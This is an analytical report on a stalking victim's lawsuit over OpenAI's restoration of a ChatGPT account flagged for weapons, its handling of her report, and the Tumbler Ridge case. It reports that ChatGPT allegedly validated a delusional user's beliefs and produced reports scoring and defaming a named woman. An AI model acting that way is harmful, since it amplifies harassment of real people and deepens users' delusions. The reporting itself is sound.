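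The result depends heavily on how common real offenders are. With 10,000 of them instead of 100, the same monitor would produce about 9,900 correct flags and 10,000 false ones, so a flag would be right about half the time. Edelson PC's footnote therefore matters more than the firm seems to have noticed, because the flag on this user is, on its own, much more credible if weapons content is widespread on ChatGPT than if it is rare.

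A company with numbers like those in the first example would have to reverse almost all its weapons flags. If its reviewers cleared 99 percent of the false flags and mistakenly cleared 5 of the 99 real offenders, they would restore 9,905 accounts, and about one in 2,000 of those would belong to someone trying to build a weapon. Almost every reversal would be correct, but the five mistaken ones could be disastrous. So the fact that OpenAI restored an account it had flagged for mass casualty weapons is not evidence of carelessness, though it sounds damning.

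That applies to reversals in general, and this user was not a random customer. His heavy use of ChatGPT for biology made a false alarm more likely than average, but his fears and his hostility toward Doe may have made a real interest in weapons more likely too. If OpenAI deactivated only the most serious cases from a much larger set of flags, its deactivations would also be right far more often than the flags in the example. Someone at the company could have resolved all this by reading the flagged passages, but we can't tell from the calculation whether anyone did.

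### Did the later arrest prove the flag right?

Edelson PC argues that the user's arrest in January 2026 "confirmed" that the original deactivation was justified and "completely necessary", because bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon are "squarely consistent" with the risk OpenAI had identified. The Decoder's report on the lawsuit makes a similar point under a heading that begins "Arrest confirms the warnings".

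The flag was a judgment about text in the account in August 2025. Police arrested the user more than four months later, but the arrest doesn't by itself show that the flag was right, because someone who discussed only breathing in August could still threaten to bomb a building in January.

The charges also fit the category poorly. People can make a bomb threat without having a bomb or knowing how to build one, and assault with a deadly weapon can involve a knife or a car. The charges do not establish that he committed either crime, because the court found him incompetent to stand trial and later ordered his release.

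The arrest is some evidence that the flag was correct, since people who later face bomb-threat charges may well be more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about bombs. But it would be strong evidence only if the arrest was much more likely to follow a correct flag than a false one. According to Doe, the user was already delusional and harassing her in August. His condition could have led to the arrest whether or not he had ever mentioned a weapon to ChatGPT, so the arrest does little to show whether the flag was correct. It better supports what Doe told OpenAI in November, that he was a stalker whose behavior was becoming "more extreme and unpredictable".

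The same reasoning also counts against OpenAI. If the flag was a false alarm, the company was right to withdraw it, but it had learned only that the user was not working on a weapon, not that he was safe. A weapons monitor would not be expected to flag the psychological reports about Doe that, by her account, he was already producing with ChatGPT.

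## How does OpenAI review flagged accounts, and when does it call the police?

According to OpenAI, trained staff check flagged accounts, customers can appeal, and the company calls the police when someone seems to pose an imminent and credible danger to others. It has loosened the test for calling the police since the summer of 2025, and it promised further changes after a mass shooting in Canada. But it has not published a rule requiring a second reviewer or a recorded reason before it restores an account.

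### Who reviews a flagged account

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) is the best guide to the rules at the time. OpenAI published it on August 26, two days before deactivating the user's account. When OpenAI detected people "planning to harm others", it sent their conversations to a small team that was trained on its usage policies and could ban them. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might refer the case to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

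The user's account may have gone to different reviewers. OpenAI's notice to him was about weapons, and the system cards from that summer mention reviewers with expertise in biological threats. A weapons specialist would have been looking for requests for help with a pathogen or a poison, and might have had no reason to open chats about an ex-girlfriend. The team described in the August 26 post would have been looking for something much closer to what Doe alleges. OpenAI has not said whether either team saw the account.

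OpenAI gave its fullest account of the reviewers' work on April 28, 2026, nineteen days after Doe sued. It wrote that reviewers consider the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". They work in secure systems that limit what they can see. They can find a violation, pass the case on for a more detailed review, or dismiss it as low risk. If reviewers already worked this way in August 2025, whoever handled the user's account could have looked well beyond the passage that set off the flag, but only if they judged the rest relevant.

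OpenAI's documents differ on whether a person always reviews a flag. The April post presents human review as routine, but *Transparency & content moderation*, an OpenAI rules page last updated six days later, says only that staff "may review flagged content". OpenAI's European Union transparency report for 2024 says that the violations behind account terminations were "typically" identified through manual review. It also describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings.

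The 2024 report is more definite about appeals against terminations, which it says "are reviewed by a human agent". This is the best public evidence that a person considered at least one of the user's appeals, and it is stronger than anything in the emails he received. It isn't proof, because the report covers customers in the EU, where the law gives people a right to challenge such decisions, and its data end eight months before his case. OpenAI could have handled American appeals differently, though it would be odd to run two systems.

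Reviews can also start with a report from outside OpenAI. According to an OpenAI help page, automated systems and trained experts check these reports. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test in which a campaign group posed as a 13-year-old in Dublin and used OpenAI's web form to report harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders. The test is only weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a report like Doe's, because the group was complaining about ChatGPT's answers, whereas Doe later wrote to the Trust and Safety team about a dangerous person.

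### Penalties and appeals

As of November 2026, OpenAI's help pages list three main penalties: a warning, a temporary suspension and permanent closure of the account. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. When choosing a penalty, it considers how serious the violation was and whether the customer has broken the rules before. When staff confirm an offense that deserves a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

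OpenAI seems to have had fewer options for handling flagged accounts in August 2025. It did not announce temporary pauses for customers who keep returning to violence until October 2026. A reviewer who thought the weapons flag was wrong but found the rest of the account worrying may have had few choices between a warning and a ban.

OpenAI "may reassess" a decision in light of new information, and it reverses the penalty if an appeal succeeds. None of its pages on appeals gives a deadline, explains what a customer has to show, or specifies whether someone other than the original reviewer must decide the appeal. In the April 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". This could suggest that an appeal can't change the decision, but it is probably just loose wording.

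The pages also don't explain what happens after OpenAI rejects an appeal. OpenAI told the user that it would consider no more requests, then restored his account the next day, apparently after he had sent another one. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Account Deactivated*, another customer says that several contacts with support produced no specific reason for the deactivation and that escalating the case to a specialist changed nothing. Without a published rule on second appeals, it is impossible to tell whether restoring the user's account was an exception or an ordinary practice that OpenAI's form letters don't mention.

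### How often does OpenAI reverse a ban?

OpenAI does not appear to publish worldwide figures on bans, appeals or reversals. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 referrals to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. It also lists 794 government requests for user data in the same period, 28 of them emergency requests. The government request figures cover only requests made to OpenAI, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacted the authorities itself.

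OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* points readers to separate templates that include information on complaints. The templates cover only customers in the EU, so they can't show how often the company reverses weapons-related deactivations in the United States. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures are higher than the number of blocked accounts.

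The European Commission reports that online platforms have reversed 30 percent of the 165 million moderation decisions that people in the EU appealed to them. Platforms therefore routinely reverse decisions on appeal, but the 30 percent rate is a poor estimate for OpenAI. Most of the appealed decisions were probably about posts, videos and advertisements, and a company should be slower to restore an account it suspects of weapons work than a deleted photograph.

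### The Tumbler Ridge account

Two months before OpenAI flagged Doe's ex-boyfriend, it had banned a customer in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, over activity related to gun violence. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then considered whether the customer had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the test for a referral.

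Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, write in their brief *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month and that employees debated whether to refer the case to the Canadian police.

On February 10, 2026, the account holder killed their mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and an education assistant at a nearby secondary school before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

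Altman apologized in April. Futurism quotes him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", and notes that OpenAI's post on community safety, published a few days later, does not mention Tumbler Ridge.

Victims and families filed seven lawsuits over the attack in April and 30 more in September, according to 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a column by a South Korean lawyer. British Columbia filed its own on September 21, seeking its public costs and a court order to change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. The victims' lawyers allege that safety staff recommended telling the police and that executives decided only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved and says the chats did not meet its threshold for a referral. 정 notes that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were or whether a report would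 have stopped the attack. Some of the chats have since become public through a journalist, and Canada's government said they raised "serious questions", according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*.

### What did OpenAI promise Canada?

O'Leary sent her letter on February 26, sixteen days after the shooting. In it, OpenAI made four promises:

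- to keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, with help from the Canadian government and outside experts
- to set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- to point people in distress to support services in their own area
- to get better at detecting people who come back after a ban, and to reassess periodically the thresholds its automated systems use for violence

The letter also disclosed that OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria. Reviewers could now refer a case even if the customer had never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioral experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the Tumbler Ridge account to the police under these criteria. That is a large concession, although OpenAI made it in hindsight.

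O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the experts "several months ago", so the new criteria may predate the shooting. If they do, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and might have found this one in time. The letter gives no date for the change and does not mention any search of old cases.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons in the last year* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon soon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged over the past year and decide whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police should see it. Read literally, the request would have covered the flag on Doe's ex-boyfriend. But it would have done little for her, since the Canadian police had no obvious role in a California case and he was already under arrest.

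OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, an average of more than two a day. O'Leary had described ChatGPT as a service for hundreds of millions of people, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to arrests.

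Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of never delivering the reforms it had promised. More than 200 referrals in three months suggest that the company is willing to call the police, but the accusation is hard to judge because, without a number from 2025, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much has changed.

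### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI defends its threshold mainly on privacy grounds. O'Leary called referrals "complex, challenging decisions" and wrote that the company must protect the vast majority of its customers, who use ChatGPT responsibly. People use ChatGPT to write crime novels, vent about their bosses and ask about attacks in the news. A threshold low enough to catch every future attacker would also send the police to many people who would never hurt anyone, for the same reason that most weapons flags can be wrong.

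In the week that OpenAI restored the user's account, much of the criticism it faced was for reporting people at all. Its August 26 post had revealed that staff read some conversations and might pass them to the police. Al-Sibai described the backlash in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, from the German technology site heise online, asked whether OpenAI scanned every chat, including those of paying customers who had opted out of having their data used for training, and which country's police would get the information. There is no evidence that this reaction influenced the decision about the user, but it put pressure on OpenAI to leave customers alone.

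Police in Brazil arrested a 36-year-old farmer after OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. According to Rijo, he spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who complains that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversations. The referral may have saved the boy's life if the accusation is true, but otherwise a man was jailed over things he typed to a chatbot.

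OpenAI cited this case as evidence that its referrals do good. His detention must have begun around June 20, so the referral was apparently not one of the 200 or so from the following quarter.

The lawyer's complaint about the missing replies is serious. If a chatbot encourages someone's violent ideas, that partly explains what he writes next, and investigators who see only his messages can't tell whether it happened.

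A company may also face a negligence claim if it stays silent or a privacy claim if it reports too readily. 정 explains that South Korea's privacy statute allows a company to volunteer a customer's data only under exceptions such as an urgent threat to life or physical safety. American law differs, but a company with customers worldwide has to worry about both kinds of claim.

These are good reasons not to call the police about every flag. They are less persuasive for Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had already read the chats and found them serious enough for a ban. They barely apply to Doe's case, where the decision was whether to restore the user's account. Keeping it closed would have disclosed nothing to anyone and intruded no further on his privacy. The argument for restoring it is that, if the flag was wrong, he had unfairly lost access to work he cared about.

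### How do the two cases compare?

| | Tumbler Ridge | Doe's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | June 2025, gun violence | August 2025, "Mass Casualty Weapons" |
| What OpenAI did with the account | Banned it | Deactivated it, rejected an appeal, then restored it |
| OpenAI's later view of the ban | Stood by it | Called it incorrect |
| Police referral | Staff considered it and decided against it | No public sign that anyone considered it |
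| Other accounts | The shooter used a second one | The user's emails suggest that he had others |
| What followed | Eight people killed and 27 injured | Alleged stalking, harassment and threats |

In the Canadian case, OpenAI identified the right kind of danger and closed the account, but allegedly failed to report what it knew. Doe's lawyers allege an earlier failure, that OpenAI identified a danger and then restored the user's account. If the weapons flag was a false alarm, OpenAI had nothing about weapons to report to the police in August.

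The Canadian case also weakens one of Doe's arguments. She needs to show that keeping her ex-boyfriend off ChatGPT would have made a difference, but the Tumbler Ridge ban neither kept the shooter off the service nor prevented the attack. Doe's ex-boyfriend could also have opened a new account, or switched to another chatbot.

But he allegedly relied on ChatGPT to write the reports about Doe, whereas a gunman doesn't need a chatbot to carry out an attack. A lasting ban might well have slowed the reports, though it would have done less to stop a voicemail or a text.

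The two cases look more alike from November 2025, when Doe herself told OpenAI that the user was dangerous. From then on, the company had a named victim and a description of what he was doing to her, which is more than an automated flag provides. Besides telling the police, OpenAI could have warned Doe about anything in his chats that threatened her, but its published rules don't mention warning potential victims. In the April 2026 post, it described contacting the police, the parents of teenagers and, through a feature it was about to introduce, a "trusted contact" chosen by the user. Given his state of mind, this user would probably not have chosen Doe, whom he was harassing.

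### Would the later changes have helped Doe?

OpenAI changed several of its practices between the reinstatement and the end of 2026. In May, it added "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks that build up over time. In the company's tests, the summaries improved the safety of responses by 52 percent in cases involving harm to others. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. On October 30, the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account.

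| Change | Likely effect in Doe's case |
| --- | --- |
| Looser criteria for police referrals, in place by February 2026 | Possibly large from November 2025 on, if OpenAI was already using them |
| Better detection of people who return after a ban, promised in February 2026 | None once OpenAI had restored the account |
| Safety summaries, May 2026 | Might have made ChatGPT more cautious about Doe |
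| Alerts to parents, July 2026 | None, because the user was 53 |
| Automatic endings and pauses, announced in October 2026 | Might have interrupted him if his chats turned violent |

The looser criteria matter most. Staff applying the older test might have looked for a stated plan, which a man convinced that his ex-girlfriend was persecuting him might never write down. They could have weighed his delusions and growing hostility together with Doe's report under the newer test. But these criteria help only if the case reaches the people who decide on referrals.

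The two changes to ChatGPT's own behavior are harder to assess. Doe says the reports about her were cruel and defamatory, but the two she filed do not discuss injuring her, so a system that looks for violence could have missed them. A temporary pause would at least have given OpenAI's staff an option between a warning and a permanent ban if they were uneasy about the account but no longer believed the weapons flag was correct.

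OpenAI has also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports could show how often the company bans people and how often it reverses those bans, but OpenAI has not committed to publishing either number. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October announcement did not include the number of accounts banned or paused.

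None of these changes tightens the rules for lifting a ban. OpenAI's public documents don't require a second reviewer, a recorded reason or a senior employee's approval to lift one, even for weapons or violence. The company may have stricter internal rules. The extra scrutiny it describes publicly is for cases that might go to the police, which it escalates for a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The 2024 EU report says internal experts regularly review the agents' performance, but that doesn't mean anyone approves a particular reversal before it takes effect.

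People outside OpenAI have proposed stronger checks, again mostly for police referrals. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. 정 argues that companies should decide in advance who makes these decisions, and should keep a record of the reasons and the chain of approval that nobody can alter.

The same idea would suit reversals, since a reviewer can write down why a weapons ban was wrong in a minute or two. In this case, a note such as "breathing research, no weapons content" would help OpenAI considerably, and a blank field would help Doe. A note could also have shown whoever read Doe's report in November what the first reviewer had checked and what they had left unread.

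A second reviewer would cost more and would keep wrongly banned customers waiting longer. OpenAI could limit the requirement to bans over weapons and violence, which should be a small share of the total. Even so, a second review might not have changed the outcome for Doe. If the flag was a false alarm, a second reviewer asked only about weapons would probably have agreed with the first. To help her, the rule would also have needed to require a check of the rest of the account for threats to other people before restoring it.

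## What other warnings did OpenAI receive, and what did it do?

OpenAI almost certainly did not ban the user after Doe reported him in November 2025, but the public evidence doesn't show whether anyone there looked into her report. Edelson PC argues in the complaint that OpenAI had received three signals of danger by then:

1. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August.
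2. The user sent the Trust and Safety team emails that "left no ambiguity about his delusional state of mind".
3. Doe identified herself as his target and asked for help.

If the flag was a false alarm, OpenAI still received genuine warnings in the user's emails and Doe's report. The only replies on record are two emails from support staff.

### What the user told OpenAI

Doe's exhibits include four emails the user sent to the Trust and Safety address, three between August 29 and early September and one in November.

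In the first email, he responded to the reinstatement by demanding time-stamped logs and a more senior manager. He attached an audio recording and assured OpenAI that he did not mean the email as "any kind of threat". He sounded aggrieved and self-important, but support agents must read many angry emails like it.

He sent the second on August 30 or 31, mainly to complain that he was still blocked. Edelson PC says he also linked to a ChatGPT report with Doe's full name in the title, the one that gave her 26 percent. He called it "AI scientific research" and said the idea came from "the greatest relational abuse I have ever been subjected to". The link may be the most important thing he sent, because anyone at OpenAI who opened it would have seen that he was using ChatGPT to grade a real woman.

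The exhibit is less clear than the complaint about whether OpenAI received the link. His note about it is at the bottom of a long email chain, below OpenAI's August 29 acknowledgment. The newest message in the chain begins, "I NEED SOME HELLP. Do you know anyone at openAI?", so he evidently sent that one to somebody outside the company. He could have added the note then, in which case OpenAI may never have seen it. He could also have typed it under the acknowledgment when he replied on August 30 or 31, as Edelson PC alleges. OpenAI's copy of the email would settle this. Even if the note arrived, an agent handling a login complaint would have had to scroll past the quoted text to find it and then click the link.

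OpenAI replied on August 31 with advice on logging in and asked him for a screen recording if that failed. The agent did not mention Doe, the weapons accusation or his state of mind.

Edelson PC attributes this reply to the Trust and Safety team. It came from that team's address, but the agent signed it "OpenAI Support". The user may therefore have been writing to an ordinary help desk the whole time, which would explain the kind of answer he got. That would be a weak defense, since OpenAI chose who answered mail sent to a Trust and Safety address.

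The third email, most likely from September 2, was far more alarming. He called the reply "frankly unhelpful", begged for a phone call and said he was writing 215 scientific papers, "plus // minus some margin of error". "I'm writing them so fast I don't even have time to read," he wrote. He also listed more than 100 files, with his own comments in capitals. Most were about breathing, but others covered papal names, remote viewing and the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered medieval book. He claimed to have written a universal law better than Newton's and planned to show Sam Altman a business prospectus.

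In this email he also called the matter one "of life or death". Edelson PC tells the court that he meant access to his account. That is roughly right, but the firm leaves out the rest of his sentence, "it's not mine so 911 is not on the table". He believed that his work would save babies from suffocating in the womb and that every hour of delay led to more deaths. The sentence shows how ill he may have been, but he was not threatening to kill himself or anyone else. The closest he came to a threat in the email was warning that he might make a public video about OpenAI.

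The exhibits contain no reply. That doesn't prove OpenAI never sent one, because Doe saw only the correspondence he chose to copy to her.

He wrote again on November 13 with the subject line "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY". He said that the medical industry had been corrupting the literature on breathing for more than a century, that government agencies ignored him, and that OpenAI should know about it "at the highest levels". He did not mention Doe, but he blind-copied her.

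These emails are strong evidence of a mental health crisis but fairly weak evidence that he was dangerous. Many people write to companies about persecution and miraculous discoveries, and most of them never hurt anybody. The link to the report about Doe is stronger evidence of danger, if OpenAI received it. Still, OpenAI had acknowledged in August that GPT-4o could miss signs of delusion, and this customer credited ChatGPT with papers he didn't have time to read. An agent could have passed the emails to someone able to examine the account without first deciding whether he was dangerous.

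### What Doe reported

Doe wrote to OpenAI at 10:39 AM on November 13 and forwarded the "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY" email. She sent her message to the agent who had answered the user in August and to two general support addresses, and copied the FBI and the San Francisco police. She gave the user's name and email address and called him "my ex-boyfriend and stalker".

She reported that he had used ChatGPT to produce a psychological analysis that scored her, and had sent it to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his own relatives. She wrote that ChatGPT made the harassment worse by letting him produce "an overwhelming scale of content" and by confirming his delusions with authoritative-looking documents. She also described severe distress and anxiety attacks.

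She asked OpenAI to do two things:

- permanently ban him and all his associated accounts
- preserve all data from his account for the previous seven months

The complaint quotes much of the email but leaves out the preservation request, which could matter if OpenAI has since deleted any of his conversations. Her dates were slightly inconsistent, because she said the seven months began in about June, only five months earlier.

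Doe did not tell OpenAI that he had threatened her physically, since the threats in her declaration all came later. Edelson PC argues for punitive damages by saying that she gave OpenAI notice that he was misusing ChatGPT to "stalk, threaten, and psychologically abuse her", but the email doesn't support the word "threaten". She also did not mention the weapons flag or the conversation titles that her lawyers later found in a screenshot.

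Even with these omissions, the report gave OpenAI good grounds to examine the account and consider a ban. The test OpenAI had published in August for contacting the police required an imminent threat of serious physical harm, and the report alone probably did not meet it. OpenAI also had less reason to contact the police because Doe had copied them on the report and written that they already had her full documentation. But the police did not have the chat logs, which only OpenAI could check for threats.

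An agent could easily have connected her report to the user's earlier emails by searching for his address and finding his complaints about an accusation of "Mass Casualty Weapons". This would have worked even if OpenAI had removed the flag from his account history when it restored his access.

### Did OpenAI promise to act?

A support agent replied at 3:22 PM the next day and copied the San Francisco police. The agent apologized for what Doe had been through, called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and invited her to send further documents in the same thread.

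Edelson PC writes that OpenAI "promised to take 'appropriate action'". The email's wording was "Where violations of our policies are identified, appropriate action is taken", which describes OpenAI's general practice and did not commit the company to act unless someone found a violation. Neither the complaint nor the application quotes the whole sentence or includes the agent's statement that "we cannot discuss user-specific enforcement actions for privacy reasons".

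The complaint makes better use of another sentence, "we are carefully reviewing the information provided", which was an unconditional statement about Doe's own report. OpenAI should have a record of that review if it took place. If nobody was reviewing the report, OpenAI told a stalking victim something false, and she may have waited for a result that was never coming.

The lawyers stress that the reply came from the support address and "not from the Trust and Safety Team". The August reply also ended with "OpenAI Support", so the two replies may differ only in the address they came from. It is still unclear whether anyone with the power to ban a customer ever saw Doe's report.

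### Which rules applied?

The conduct Doe described easily met the condition in OpenAI's reply, because it violated the plain text of the usage policies. The version that took effect on October 29, 2025, fifteen days before her report, bars using OpenAI's services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Edelson PC also quotes bans on profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorization and on classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, including "social scoring".

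The last of these, read literally, covers a report that grades a named woman on twelve dimensions and gives her a final score, even though it sounds like a rule for governments and companies that rate people in bulk.

The complaint says that these rules applied "at all relevant times", but an earlier version with different wording, from January 2025, was in force when OpenAI restored the account and when the user sent his first three emails. That version probably had similar rules on harassment. What appears to be OpenAI's 2024 text, reposted by a company called WiredWhite, bans sharing ChatGPT's output to "bully, harass, defame" or otherwise harm others, and OpenAI would have had little reason to drop that rule in January 2025. Whether the January version had equally specific rules on profiling and scoring is less certain.

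| Date | What OpenAI received | Policies in force | Rules that fit the reports about Doe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 29 to about September 2 | The user's first three emails | January 2025 | Probably a ban on sharing output to harass or defame |
| November 13 | The user's fourth email and Doe's report | October 2025 | Harassment and defamation, profiling, social scoring |

OpenAI could have acted against the user in either period, but it had the clearest grounds in November. By then it had explicit rules, a named victim and an offer of documents. An agent would still have needed to verify the story, because some people make false reports about their exes. OpenAI could have done that by searching the user's account for the victim's name.

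### Did OpenAI do nothing?

Edelson PC says repeatedly that OpenAI "did nothing" after the November report. One piece of evidence for this is that Doe received no further message from OpenAI, but it is weak because the agent had told her that the company would not discuss enforcement. She would have heard nothing even if OpenAI had banned or warned the man she reported.

Doe infers from "further communications" that he still had access to ChatGPT, but she doesn't identify the communications or explain how they showed this. He may also have had more than one account, so new ChatGPT material would not prove that this account was still open.

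Her lawyers go further in the application, telling the court that the account was "active and unrestricted until Plaintiff's counsel demanded action". They cite no source for this. They might know it from their correspondence with OpenAI's lawyers in April 2026, but they had no access to the account and probably couldn't rule out a warning or a temporary restriction in the months before.

The best evidence that OpenAI did not permanently ban the account in November is the company's own statement, reported by Bloomberg Government, that it suspended the account on April 8, 2026. It would probably not have needed to suspend an account it had already banned. The user may not have used the account throughout that period, since he was in custody for much of early 2026, but he was free for about two months after Doe's report.

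OpenAI also said, in Bloomberg Government's paraphrase, that it acted when it was "first informed of the situation". That may be accurate if "the situation" means his impending release from custody, but OpenAI's November 14 email contradicts it if the phrase means his harassment of Doe.

OpenAI may have reviewed the account and found no violation. It may instead have sent the user a warning, but that seems unlikely. He had protested loudly about his last penalty and copied Doe on his complaints, and nothing in the exhibits suggests that he protested about a new one. OpenAI's first press statement about the lawsuit doesn't mention Doe's report. If OpenAI had investigated the report, it would have had some reason to say so, although lawyers often advise clients to say as little as possible.

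The complaint also alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI failed to help prosecutors after the user's arrest, but it does not specify whether prosecutors asked for help. Prosecutors could have sought a warrant for the chat logs, and the San Francisco police had known since November that OpenAI might hold relevant records.

"Did not ban him" is therefore well supported, while "did nothing" is a reasonable suspicion.

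### "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation"

Edelson PC's most disturbing evidence about the account is the screenshot with these two conversation titles, which the lawyers place at three points in the timeline. In the complaint's introduction, the August reviewer could already see the titles. The body of the complaint dates the screenshot to late September and uses the titles as evidence that the user's thinking was "continuing to escalate after OpenAI restored his account". The application puts them after Doe's November report, as an example of how the harassment grew worse.

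The first two versions are difficult to reconcile, because the August reviewer could not have read conversations that took place after the reinstatement, and older conversations don't show that he got worse afterward. Bloomberg Government repeated the introduction's version of "Violence list expansion" in its first report on the lawsuit, so many people will have read that OpenAI restored the account with that title in view, which the screenshot doesn't establish.

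The titles are more useful for judging what OpenAI did in November. Both conversations existed by late September, so unless the user deleted them, anyone who opened his account after Doe's report could have found them. Edelson PC also makes this argument, which is much stronger than the claim about August. A reviewer who had just read a stalking complaint should have opened a conversation called "Violence list expansion".

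It is unclear what the reviewer would have found there. In the application, the lawyers write that ChatGPT "began consulting on violent plans against third parties", but as evidence they cite only the screenshot and Doe's description of it. ChatGPT usually generates conversation titles automatically, so the wording may not be the user's.

The second title probably refers to the user's theory about sleep apnea in pregnancy, not to a plan to suffocate anyone. The law professor Eugene Volokh makes the same guess in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*. The word "calculation" supports this reading, because the file list that the user had sent OpenAI about three weeks earlier mentions 400 million suffocations a night, a figure somebody must have calculated. The readable text of the conversation open in the screenshot also fits, as it is code for a web page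 about children who struggle to breathe.

"Violence list expansion" is harder to explain away. It could have been a list of people he wanted to hurt, as the complaint implies by suggesting that his fixation was "widening to new targets". But he also collected words and grievances obsessively. His files include a "Lexicon-Obfuscation Matrix", which is a paper on misleading phrases about breathing, and another paper called "Crucifixion as Airway Horror". A list of violent words or of supposed medical atrocities would fit among them. The title is a good reason to read the conversation, but it isn't enough to tell what was in it.

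### What happened after the report

On November 15, two days after Doe wrote to OpenAI, the user left her a voicemail saying, "You harmed young people and they're women." Edelson PC calls the voicemail an escalation, though it was an accusation rather than a threat.

The next dated message in Doe's declaration came more than six weeks later, on December 30, when he left a voicemail "just checking to see if you're alive" and said he had no idea whether someone had "nabbed you and put you 6 feet under". The next day he left the voicemail about walking away "with your legs intact", the clearest threat of violence in the public evidence.

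Later on December 31, he sent Doe and her family the Base64 message about her disappearance. The lawyers call this a death threat, but he may have believed that she was missing. In July he had written "After you disappeared" about her decision to stop answering him, and the December 30 voicemail suggests the same confusion. Whatever he meant, her family had every reason to be terrified, because the coded message questioned whether she was alive and came on the same day that he had threatened her legs.

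Edelson PC faults OpenAI because no safeguard stopped him from using ChatGPT to encode the message. Even if he did use ChatGPT, this would have been difficult to catch. Base64 is an ordinary format that free websites and most computers can produce, and the message contains no threat that a filter would easily recognize. A system would have needed to know who Doe was and what he had been doing to her. OpenAI had that information in her November report, but nothing suggests that it reached ChatGPT or the systems that monitored his chats.

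The last dated message is a January 6 text in which he asked who was going to kill her. Doe also swears that he spoofed her company email address, contacted her former employers and disclosed private medical information, but she gives no dates for this. The exhibits include no ChatGPT report about her that clearly dates from after November 13. She says he kept making and sending these reports once he had his account back. The chat logs should show whether he was still doing so after OpenAI told her it was reviewing her own report.

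## How did OpenAI and the court respond to the lawsuit?

OpenAI suspended the user's accounts within about a day of hearing from Doe's lawyers. It did not commit to most of the other steps they wanted, and it has not publicly explained why it restored his access in August 2025. On April 13, 2026, a judge ordered the company to keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. No news outlet appears to have reported what happened at the May hearing.

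### What OpenAI offered before the hearing

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers on April 8, the day the criminal court ordered the user's release. According to Edelson PC, they asked OpenAI to confirm that it would:

- terminate his account
- notify Doe if he tried to use ChatGPT
- notify any other victims and the police
- give Doe his full chat logs

Before 10 a.m. the next day, Doe's lawyers emailed notice that they would seek a temporary restraining order. OpenAI's lawyers, from Mayer Brown, replied that they would appear in court and were still deciding how far to oppose the request. Later on April 9, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that, "pending a full review", OpenAI would suspend the account and take some steps to stop the user from opening new ones.

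Edelson PC told the court that OpenAI "refuses" to do the rest. The firm quotes only a few words from the emails, and "pending a full review" could mean that OpenAI had postponed its answer rather than refused. But OpenAI had told Doe in November that it was already reviewing her report, so she had little reason to be patient with another review.

Suspension was also less than the permanent ban she had requested. "They can always reinstate it, just like they did before," her lawyer J. Eli Wade-Scott told The San Francisco Standard, as quoted in Hoodline's *S.F. Woman Says ChatGPT Fueled Ex’s Violent Spiral* (2026). His worry was reasonable, since OpenAI had once reversed its decision on this account in less than a day.

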